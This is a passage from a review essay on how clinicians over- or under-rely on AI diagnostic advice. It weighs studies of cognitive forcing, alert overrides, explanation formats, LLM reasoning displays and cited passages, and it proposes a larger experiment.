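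The two studies are compatible because Behzad's participants saw a figure that the researchers had already calculated, whereas the physicians had to work out the system's reliability from individual outcomes. Hospitals should therefore not expect doctors to discover a system's weaknesses through use alone. Learning on a real ward would be even harder, because outcomes may take days to appear and treatment can hide whether a warning was correct. Calculating and displaying the system's record looks more promising, but Behzad's experiment tested this only on lay people guessing incomes.

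### Time, annoyance and routine clicks

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, propose building nudges towards reflection into clinical software. For a tool that estimates a patient's chance of surviving a year after treatment, they suggest brief questions or a checklist where physicians would record which other factors or expert opinions they consulted to support or challenge the estimate. The answers could also help researchers study how the tool affects decisions. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke base the idea on experiments in which short questions prompted people to consider other viewpoints, but did not test it with physicians.

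Even a short step takes a lot of time if it appears often. In the earlier example of a ward with 116 sepsis warnings, a 30-second wait for each would add 58 minutes, most of it spent on false alarms. The extra work could also worsen under-reliance. *SimClinician* (2025) cites evidence that physicians under heavy mental load are more likely to reject algorithmic advice, which sometimes harms patients.

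Annoyance is a problem if it stops people using the system, as Buçinca and colleagues expect. Clinicians may also learn to complete a forcing step without thinking, by ticking every box or entering an arbitrary first answer to see the advice. Participants in Naiseh's think-aloud study began to skim explanations within a single session. Buçinca's experiment lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show whether forcing would still work after a month. *Who Does What?* notes that some research has found that forcing can worsen automation bias.

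The obvious response is to interrupt clinicians less often. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. *Adjust for Trust* gives this some support, since it found a benefit from occasional explanations. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed showing AI assistance only when clinicians are unsure. That would save time, but a clinician who was confident and wrong would get no help.

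Selective forcing also needs a way to identify doubtful recommendations. A system could require clinicians to give their own answer first whenever its accuracy on similar patients was low. In Behzad's experiment, that rule would have applied to only half of the AI's errors, because the other half did not come with a low accuracy figure.

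## The view that rejecting correct advice is the neglected harm

Cognitive forcing is mainly a remedy for accepting wrong advice. Some researchers think that rejecting correct advice does more damage and gets less attention. If a doctor dismisses a correct sepsis warning, the patient goes without antibiotics, but the result looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

Remedies for over-reliance can make people more likely to reject correct advice. Cognitive forcing made Buçinca's participants somewhat less accurate when the advice was right, and under-reliance rose slightly with the tool that Le and colleagues tested. In *Adjust for Trust*, even doctors whose trust wasn't low rejected correct diagnoses more often than highly trusting doctors accepted wrong ones.

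### Experiments in which under-reliance cost more

The most direct evidence comes from *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), in which 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull. Each read the same 50 CT scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice lowered performance more than accepting wrong advice did, and participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. The annotations reduced these rejections and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

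*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026; final version in *The Lancet Digital Health*) reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading alone (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who was right on 75% of scans alone would be right on about 85% with this help. Because the comparison is with no AI, part of that gain comes from the prediction itself rather than the annotations.

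The AI was right on 80% of the scans, which partly explains why under-reliance caused more errors. Each participant had 40 chances to reject correct advice and only ten to accept wrong advice. Someone who rejected 15% of the correct predictions and accepted half of the wrong ones would make six errors from under-reliance and five from over-reliance, despite handling wrong advice much worse. The experiment shows which type of reliance caused more errors in total with a fairly accurate system, but it doesn't show that clinicians are by nature too sceptical.

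Measures that separate rejecting correct advice from accepting wrong advice suggest that clinicians are too sceptical, at least when they answer first. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, combined six studies in which over 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy videos. They gave a diagnosis, saw advice that was right about 80% of the time, and then gave a final diagnosis. When the advice contradicted their first answer, the odds of keeping a wrong answer were about two to one, and the odds of giving up a right one were about one to five. These odds correspond to a RAIR of roughly 35% and an RSR of over 80%. The exception was the spinal X-ray study, in which seven orthopaedic specialists usually switched to correct advice.

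The combined results cover only people who answered before seeing the advice, so they can't show how much the order matters. People who have just committed themselves to a diagnosis may defend it, which Cabitza and colleagues call self-anchoring bias. Answering first could therefore be part of the reason the RAIR is low. If so, under-reliance may be milder in ordinary use, but designers who make clinicians answer first to curb over-reliance will cause some under-reliance.

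*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports similar figures for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Correct advice helped examiners fix a wrong first decision in 8% of cases. In 16%, they disregarded correct advice and made a wrong diagnosis. In some of these errors, examiners abandoned a right answer that the AI supported, so stubbornness does not explain them all.

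### How explanations put clinicians off

In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) searched the literature up to March 2023 and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on factors such as their form. Clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations tended to increase trust, while complex or contradictory ones could undermine it.

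The review warns of "blind distrust" when doctors can't understand an explanation, and of blind trust when an explanation is too simple and hides the system's limits. None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate. The studies measured trust mostly through questionnaires and interviews, which help explain why clinicians might reject advice but don't show how often they reject correct advice.

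In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing fluids and vasopressors for four real patients with sepsis. The advice came from AI Clinician, a system Nagendran and colleagues had also used. Each clinician received no advice for one patient and only a written recommendation for another. For the other two, the recommendation came with a chart showing either the five measurements that best characterised the patient's condition or a comparison of five possible treatments.

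The researchers chose patients for whom the AI's advice differed from common practice. Clinicians made the same overall choice as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they didn't. Of the two charts, the chart of measurements made clinicians rate the AI as more useful, but neither noticeably changed how often they agreed with it.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
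|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Adopted some parts and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice completely or overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

One negotiator agreed with a recommendation to start a vasopressor but preferred to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Simple counts of acceptance and rejection, including RAIR and RSR, do not capture a decision like this. Sivaraman and colleagues think negotiation comes closest to appropriate reliance when there is no single right treatment, because negotiators considered several plausible options and had specific reasons for departing from the advice.

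The sessions also showed several ways in which a display can put clinicians off:

- **Too little detail.** The short list in the 2015 balance study led participants to think the system had ignored the patient's history, and Sivaraman's participants had similar doubts when a chart left out a measurement they considered important.
- **Reasons that don't match clinical reasoning.** One clinician could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would favour fluids over a vasopressor, and went against the advice. The chart explained how the software had classified the patient, but not why the treatment followed from that.
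- **Implausible features.** The system sometimes recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The software had sorted past doses into five levels, and the levels were low because most patients received little fluid in any four-hour period.
- **Overload.** Clinicians rated cases as about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the comparison of treatments than when they had no AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a 2023 study of chemotherapy prescribing in which several participants were reluctant to use a tool because its explanations took so much effort.

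A single recommendation that looks wrong can also damage trust in the whole system. When the AI suggested a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low, one clinician said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." Sivaraman and colleagues note that some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, so the advice may have been reasonable. An explanation that included this evidence and flagged the advice as unusual might have kept the clinician's attention. Jacobs and colleagues had proposed a similar approach for unusual antidepressants.

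Genuine errors may have the same effect. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, cite research showing that people forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a person's. They also compared their own participants, who saw only correct advice, with those in an earlier study, who saw both correct and wrong advice about the same kind of X-rays. The earlier group rated the correct AI advice lower. Seeing wrong advice may have lowered their opinion of the correct advice, but the two groups could have differed in other ways.

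Sivaraman's study can't show how much harm these reactions do, because nobody knows the right treatment for each patient. Some rejections were probably sensible. Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, for example from raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluids would help. The system didn't have the results of such tests, so a clinician who had done one would have a good reason to overrule it.

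Better explanations don't always solve the problem either. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that explanations of a tool for estimating fetal age increased clinicians' confidence but not their trust or reliance, and some clinicians performed worse with them. The annotations on brain scans may have worked better because they pointed to something the reader could check directly.

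### Overridden alerts

Override rates for alerts in electronic records measure how often clinicians reject advice in practice. Most high rates are hard to interpret because they include both mistaken overrides and justified decisions to ignore a bad alert.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Primary care clinicians overrode 742 of them (60%). In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. All three can be good reasons not to change a prescription immediately, though choosing a reason from a list doesn't prove the clinician followed through.

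Reviewing patients' charts gives a better idea of which overrides were justified, but two older studies of medication alerts reached very different results. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* summarises a 2020 study of over 16,000 drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode nearly 96% of them, and reviewers judged 45.4% of these overrides appropriate. For the most serious interactions, clinicians overrode 87% of alerts, and reviewers judged almost none of these overrides appropriate. Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events* describes an intensive-care study in which reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate.

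The intensive-care study also recorded possible and definite harm from drugs. There were 16.5 such events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. At those rates, inappropriate overrides accounted for about 74 of the 129 events, although they were only 18% of all overrides. Some of these patients would have been harmed even if the doctor had followed the alert, but the overall override rate is still a poor measure of danger because it counts both kinds of override equally.

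Much of this under-reliance starts with bad alerts rather than bad explanations. Repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). Other alerts appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to check a patient's usual medicines that interrupts doctors who open the record before the pharmacist has finished checking those medicines. A more persuasive explanation would only waste more of the doctor's time. The intensive-care researchers sensibly recommended suppressing the kinds of alert that clinicians are usually right to override.

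### Weighing the two errors

How harmful it is to reject correct advice, compared with accepting wrong advice, depends on how often the clinician and the system are each right when they disagree. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the advice is right and the clinician's first answer is wrong in 25, and the reverse is true in eight. In the other 67, both are right or both are wrong.

Raising RAIR by ten percentage points would prevent 2.5 errors (10% of 25), while raising RSR by the same amount would prevent only 0.8 (10% of eight). If all errors are equally harmful, a designer who can improve only one should choose RAIR.

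The choice changes if errors caused by wrong advice are worse. The table counts the harm from one error of under-reliance as one unit.

| Harm from an error caused by wrong advice | Harm prevented by raising RAIR ten points | Harm prevented by raising RSR ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 units | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 3.125 units | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 units | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The break-even point is 25 ÷ 8, or just over three. Above that, reducing over-reliance prevents more harm.

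In Buçinca's experiment, forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points and lowered accuracy on correct advice by about five. With the numbers above, if RSR rose by 16 points and RAIR fell by five, forcing would prevent 1.28 errors and cause 1.25. Clinicians would be better at telling right advice from wrong, but they would make almost as many mistakes as before and take longer over each case.

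There may also be more room to improve RAIR. The figures in *Calibrating Reliance* imply that clinicians would make about 16 errors by rejecting correct advice and one or two by accepting wrong advice. Each error from accepting wrong advice would have to be at least ten times as harmful for the total harm to be equal.

This argument assumes that the system is more accurate than the clinician. Here the system is right in 17 more cases out of 100 than the clinician alone, the difference between 25 and eight. If a specialist outperformed the system by the same margin, the two numbers would swap, and protecting the specialist's correct answers from wrong advice would matter more.

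A hospital also has to consider the consequences of each mistake, as well as whether the advice was right. Of the 116 hypothetical sepsis warnings described earlier, 18 were correct and 98 were false. If a doctor initially thought that none of these patients had sepsis, raising RAIR by ten points would catch 1.8 more cases, while raising RSR by ten points would avoid 9.8 unnecessary treatments. Over-reliance produces more errors in this example, but the missed cases caused by under-reliance are more dangerous. Catching the extra cases would be worth more than avoiding the extra treatments only if missing sepsis were over five times as harmful as treating someone who didn't have it.

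### Errors a system causes and errors it fails to prevent

One can reasonably object that the two errors are not morally equal. In the eight cases where the clinician was right and the advice wrong, a patient harmed by the advice would have been fine if the hospital had not installed the system. In the other 25, a patient whose doctor rejects correct advice is no worse off than without the system. People often judge causing harm more severely than failing to prevent it, and doctors have a particular duty not to injure their patients.

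This justifies giving more weight to errors caused by wrong advice, but in the example the weight has to exceed three. A weight that high is hard to defend from the patient's point of view, because an undetected brain haemorrhage does the same damage whether the doctor ignored a correct warning or believed a false reassurance. Doctors also prescribe blood thinners, which cause some dangerous bleeds, because they prevent a greater number of strokes.

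The objection is strongest when a hospital is deciding whether to install a system, and weaker when it has installed one and is choosing between two interfaces. If the hospital adds a warning that makes doctors more sceptical, and some of them then reject correct advice they would otherwise have accepted, the hospital's choice has caused those errors too. Doctors may also face legal consequences for rejecting advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who do so would be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

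A better reason to worry about wrong advice is that software can repeat the same mistake. The biased model in Jabbour's experiment gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. A hospital using such a model could repeatedly harm one group of patients, whereas doctors working independently would be less likely to all make the same error. Making doctors more sceptical in general is a poor remedy, because they would also reject correct advice about younger patients. Checking the system's results by age group could reveal the fault, and the hospital could then withhold the advice for older patients until the developer fixed it.

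## Do explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

Making clinicians more sceptical of all advice leads them to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice. An explanation could avoid this trade-off if it gave clinicians grounds to reject wrong recommendations and accept correct ones. The four views lead to different predictions about what happens when a hospital adds an explanation to its advice.

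| View | Acceptance of correct advice | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations persuade more than they inform | Rises | Rises by about as much |
| Explanations fail because of poor design | Rises with a good design | Falls with a good design |
| The decision process matters more | Changes little | Changes little |
| Rejecting correct advice is the neglected harm | Rises | May rise, but at a lower cost |

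Researchers who worry mainly about clinicians rejecting correct advice could accept a persuasive explanation, provided the system is usually right. The other views conflict, and choosing between them requires studies that report results separately for correct and wrong advice.

Many studies don't show whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, of which 53 looked at explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, these features made the advice easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, the format mattered, and some formats added mental effort or led to over-reliance. These counts can't show whether clinicians got better at judging the advice.

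A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether clinicians can tell right advice from wrong. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions, was 83.8% when the AI explained its predictions and 79.1% when it didn't. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. This is good evidence that explanations can help, but the radiologists may simply have followed the AI more often.

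### Displays that raise acceptance of all advice

An experiment run in 2022 and published in 2024 did separate the two. 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was correct for six and wrong for two. As an explanation, some physicians saw a box drawn around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. The table shows how often they reached the right diagnosis.

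| Advice | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

Physicians clearly did better with the boxes when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, both groups did about equally badly, and the small difference could be due to chance. Physicians also accepted the advice faster with the boxes, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers interpreted as reliance without checking. The researchers found no significant difference in how useful physicians thought the two forms were, so physicians may not have noticed that the boxes affected their behaviour.

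These results fit the persuasion view better than the design view, but they don't establish it. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the boxes may have helped physicians or the examples may have hindered them. Each physician saw only two wrong recommendations, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on over-reliance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows the same pattern more clearly, although its 240 participants were lay people judging the prices of used cars. It tested written explanations and also tested splitting the AI's advice by data source. Some participants saw only an overall verdict on whether a price was reasonable. Others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the car's specifications. A medical system could likewise show separate conclusions from a scan and from the patient's blood tests, and clinicians have asked for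 this kind of detail.

The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the two partial verdicts agreed and when they conflicted. Agreement between the partial verdicts was therefore no guide to whether to trust the advice.

| Partial verdicts | Behaviour | Overall verdict only | Split verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Accepted correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
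| Agreed | Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Conflicted | Accepted correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Conflicted | Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the two partial verdicts agreed, participants took this as confirmation, even though both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. They made no use of conflicts between the verdicts and were no more careful when they saw one, but nobody had told them what a conflict meant. In a real system, conflicts between data sources might well predict errors, and showing them would then give people something worth acting on.

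People who saw both split verdicts and written explanations accepted 77.4% of correct advice and 64.6% of wrong advice. Those who saw a bare verdict accepted 67.8% of correct advice and 56.2% of wrong advice. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice was about 12 percentage points in both groups. Accuracy was still higher in the group that saw split verdicts and explanations (66.9%, compared with 61.8%) because the AI was right three times out of four.

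### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Evidence from clinicians using a language model is more favourable to explanations, though harder to interpret. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The cases came from a quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but participants had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

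- **No AI** (24 radiologists)
- **Plain answer** (24 radiologists): one diagnosis with little or no reasoning
- **Differential diagnosis** (30 radiologists): five possible diagnoses, the likeliest first, each with a short justification
- **Step-by-step reasoning** (23 radiologists): one diagnosis and the reasoning that led to it

The advice came from a 2024 version of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The researchers left its mistakes in. In the table, accepting a diagnosis means giving the model's first choice as the final answer. The table shows ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported acceptance separately for cases with sound explanations and cases with faulty ones.

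| Display | Model's first choice correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Accepted correct diagnoses | Accepted wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The accuracy changes are relative to the group without AI, and only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning lets physicians assess whether the model is right, so they follow good advice and override bad advice.

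Their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who read the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a plain answer, but they accepted more of the correct ones. That would still mean they were better at telling right advice from wrong, and it counts against the fear that fluent reasoning makes clinicians defer to whatever a language model produces, though it isn't evidence that the reasoning helped them notice mistakes.

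The radiologists also may not have been checking the steps closely. They accepted correct diagnoses in 90.8% of cases when the reasoning was sound and in 94.0% when it was faulty. But in the other two groups, faulty explanations made people less willing to accept a correct diagnosis.

The results for the differential diagnosis are more worrying, because clinicians in the 2015 balance study had asked for this kind of explanation. The model's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those seven the right diagnosis was second on the list. Radiologists accepted most of the wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so readers stop searching. They cite older research on "fault trees", diagrams of possible causes, in which people failed to notice how much was missing. This could explain the four cases where the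 right diagnosis was absent, but not the three where it was listed second. In those three, the ranking may have steered radiologists to the first option. Length is unlikely to be the cause, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189.

### Why the advantage of reasoning is uncertain

The comparison is seriously confounded because asking the model to reason in steps changed its answers as well as its explanations. It got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned in steps, 15 when it gave a plain answer, and 13 when it ranked a list. The radiologists in the step-by-step group therefore received better advice.

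One additional correct answer in 20 could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five percentage points if everyone followed it, which is most of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point lead over the plain-answer group. Three additional correct answers could raise accuracy by up to 15 points, more than that group's 9.7-point lead over the differential-diagnosis group. The model's mistakes also fell on different cases in each format. The wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been more plausible than those in the other groups, which would make the lists look more misleading than they are.

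Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether differences in the model's correctness explained the advantage of reasoning, and the results conflicted. In a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the advantage remained. With reasoning, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times those with a plain answer and 2.8 times those with a differential diagnosis. The second analysis, which conflicted with this result, included only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three.

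| Display | Accuracy on matched cases |
|---|---|
| No AI | 77.6% |
| Plain answer | 89.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.0% |

On these cases, reasoning had no significant advantage, and the differential diagnosis did slightly better. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this analysis drops the cases in which the AI made the most difference. But in those cases the groups also received different advice, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the explanation. The matched comparison is the fairer test, though accuracy was already close to 95%, which left little room for one format to do better than another. The regression uses more of the data, but it can adjust only for whether an answer was wrong, not for how convincing the error was.

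Asking a model to reason in steps can probably improve the decisions of the radiologists who use it, but whether they benefit from reading the reasoning is unknown. If they don't, a hospital could let the model reason and show radiologists only the result.

### Citations that appear to support the answer

A cited source should be easier to check than a chain of reasoning, because the physician can compare the passage with the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use such citations. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages and gives them to a language model to answer from. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all.

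For every question, the physician went through three steps:

1. Choose an answer alone.
2. Read CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and mark each passage as supporting the answer or not.
3. Keep the first answer or change it.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time (110 answers), a rate called relative AI reliance (RAIR). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time, which is their relative self-reliance (RSR), and gave in to the wrong advice about 35% of the time (23 answers). They adopted correct advice much more often than wrong advice, so they were telling the two apart to some extent.

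The picture changes when the results are split by what the physicians thought of the citations.

| Physician's judgement | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage supports the answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| No passage supports the answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians who saw no support almost never abandoned a right answer, but they kept a wrong one in two-thirds of the cases where they could have corrected it. Physicians who saw support corrected the wrong answer in most such cases, but they also abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases, nearly as often as they adopted correct advice.

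Chanda and colleagues think the problem is passages that are about the same subject as a question but don't answer it. Suppose the question is which of two kinds of rosacea a patient has, and the system picks the wrong one. A textbook passage on facial redness in rosacea would look relevant, and a hurried reader might count it as support for the system's answer, although redness occurs in both kinds.

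Physicians' reading of the citations did carry some information about whether CORA was right, but it was far from reliable, and they acted on it with more confidence than it deserved. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support in the citations, and on 65.8% of the others. For the disagreements in the table, physicians likewise saw support for 121 of the 171 correct answers (71%) and for 23 of the 48 wrong ones (48%).

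None of this proves that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds, because Chanda and colleagues did not control how good the citations looked. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read a vague passage generously, while one who was sure of a different answer may have dismissed the same passage. Confidence would then explain both the rating and the decision. Physicians had instructions to judge the passages separately from the answer, but people can't always do that.

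The most striking figures also come from small groups. If three of the 23 decisions had gone the other way, the RSR of 34.8% would have moved by 13 points. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Two features of the procedure make it hard to predict what would happen in a clinic. Physicians had to rate every passage, which is a form of cognitive forcing, and they might check the sources less if they didn't have to. The researchers also hid the titles of the guidelines and textbook, and a respected guideline's name beside a wrong answer could be even more persuasive than the passage alone. Every physician saw citations, so the study can't show whether they would have judged CORA's answers better or worse without them.

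### Deliberately faulty explanations

If an explanation works only by reassuring people, a nonsensical one should work as well as a sensible one. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested this with eight clinicians, four with one to three years' experience and four with slightly more. The clinicians set insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in three rounds at least a week apart, first without AI, then with a recommended dose, and then with the dose and a list of the factors behind it, such as recent blood sugar readings.

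| Support | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The clinicians' error was the distance between their dose and the one three specialists had agreed on. It was slightly, but not significantly, smaller when they saw an explanation with the recommended dose than when they saw the recommended dose alone. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice, because the clinicians saw the same patients each time.

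For ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations without the clinicians' knowledge, so that each factor appeared with another factor's effect. An expert check removed any shuffled explanations that happened to make medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for less experienced clinicians.

This result is evidence against the strongest form of the persuasion view, because the content of the explanation evidently mattered. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers had tampered with the explanations, not the doses. A clinician who rejected a dose after reading a nonsensical explanation may have been rejecting good advice, which would be reasonable but harmful. He and colleagues also combined accuracy and confidence into one benefit score, so a lower score could mean that clinicians chose worse doses or that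 they were less sure of the same doses, as careful readers should be. With eight people and ten cases, the test shows that bad explanations can do damage, but not how they do it.

### Layout and the system's reliability

The same reasons might help more if they were laid out better. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners 40 lung cases each, with advice from a conversational AI. The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. They also tested two versions of the AI, one of which was wrong more often than the other.

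| Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Time per case | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 |

Layout affected time, workload and trust, but not accuracy. Doctors trusted highlighted text most and tables least, yet did equally well with both.

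However, the experiment was a weak test of whether doctors can tell right advice from wrong. Participants chose from three possible diagnoses and were almost always right, even with the less reliable AI (95.5%, against 97.5% with the more reliable one). These percentages imply only about 31 mistakes in 880 decisions, too few to compare four layouts. Chu and colleagues also did not report the cases with wrong advice separately. The study does show that doctors noticed the difference in reliability. Their trust averaged 2.72 with the less reliable AI and 4.66 with the other, and they spent about 14 seconds longer on each case with the less reliable one, perhaps because they were checking more.

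The best way to display an explanation may depend on the kind of mistake clinicians need to catch. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists compared explanations from a system that judges how far a cancer has spread. One kind of display let them check individual tumours on the scan and spot a wrongly marked lesion, but it did not let them check how the system had combined the lesions into an overall stage. The display they trusted most followed clinical reasoning, and its familiarity increased their confidence in the system. An abstract display that they found hard to interpret lowered their confidence when it revealed mistakes in the overall decision. These findings are interview comments, not counts of errors caught, but they suggest that designers should identify the errors a system tends to make and choose a display that reveals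 each one.

### The experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments shows that an explanation makes clinicians reject more wrong advice while still accepting correct advice, but they don't rule it out either. In most of them, the groups differed in something besides the explanation, or too few recommendations were wrong to tell.

A better experiment would hold the advice constant. Researchers could let the model reason in steps for every case, save its diagnosis, and vary only what appears on the screen. This would remove the confound in the radiology experiment. Clinicians would then see one of four displays, chosen at random:

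- the diagnosis alone
- the diagnosis with the model's reasoning
- the same diagnosis at the top of a list of alternatives
- the diagnosis with reasoning taken from a different patient

The last display would serve as a placebo. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar design for citations. It would pair correct and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

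A study's ability to detect whether explanations change how often clinicians accept wrong advice depends more on the number of wrong recommendations than on the total number of cases. Suppose clinicians accept half of all wrong advice without an explanation, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. They would need about 390 decisions on wrong advice in each group if every decision were independent. But decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If each clinician saw ten wrong recommendations, and the correlation between one person's decisions was 0.1, each group would need 1.9 times as many decisions (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 740. That would take 74 clinicians per group, or about 300 across four groups. In Spitzer's experiment, the step-by-step group made 92 decisions on wrong advice, all about the same four patients.

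An experiment of this size is realistic, since Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 clinicians. Wrong recommendations should not be too frequent, because clinicians who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. If one recommendation in four was wrong, each clinician would read 40 cases, 10 of them with wrong recommendations. The errors should also range from obvious slips to plausible misdiagnoses, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual patients.

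Half of the clinicians in each group should record their own diagnosis before seeing the advice. Their answers would let the researchers calculate RAIR and RSR, and comparing the two halves would show how much answering first changes reliance.

The results could then separate the views. If the model's reasoning lowered acceptance of wrong advice and reasoning taken from another patient's case did not, clinicians would be using the content, as the design view predicts. If both kinds of reasoning raised acceptance of right and wrong advice alike, the persuasion view would be correct, at least for this kind of explanation. If answering first changed decisions more than any of the displays did, designers would do better to change when clinicians see the advice than how the explanation is worded.

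## Which clinicians are misled, and under what conditions?

An experiment's average result can hide large differences between clinicians. If experienced doctors recognize a bad explanation but novices believe it, a hospital shouldn't give both groups the same display. Two prominent experiments seem to conflict on whether expertise protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. In one, on skin disease, wrong advice hardly changed primary care physicians' accuracy. In the other, on mammograms, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong.

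### How written reasons affected lay people

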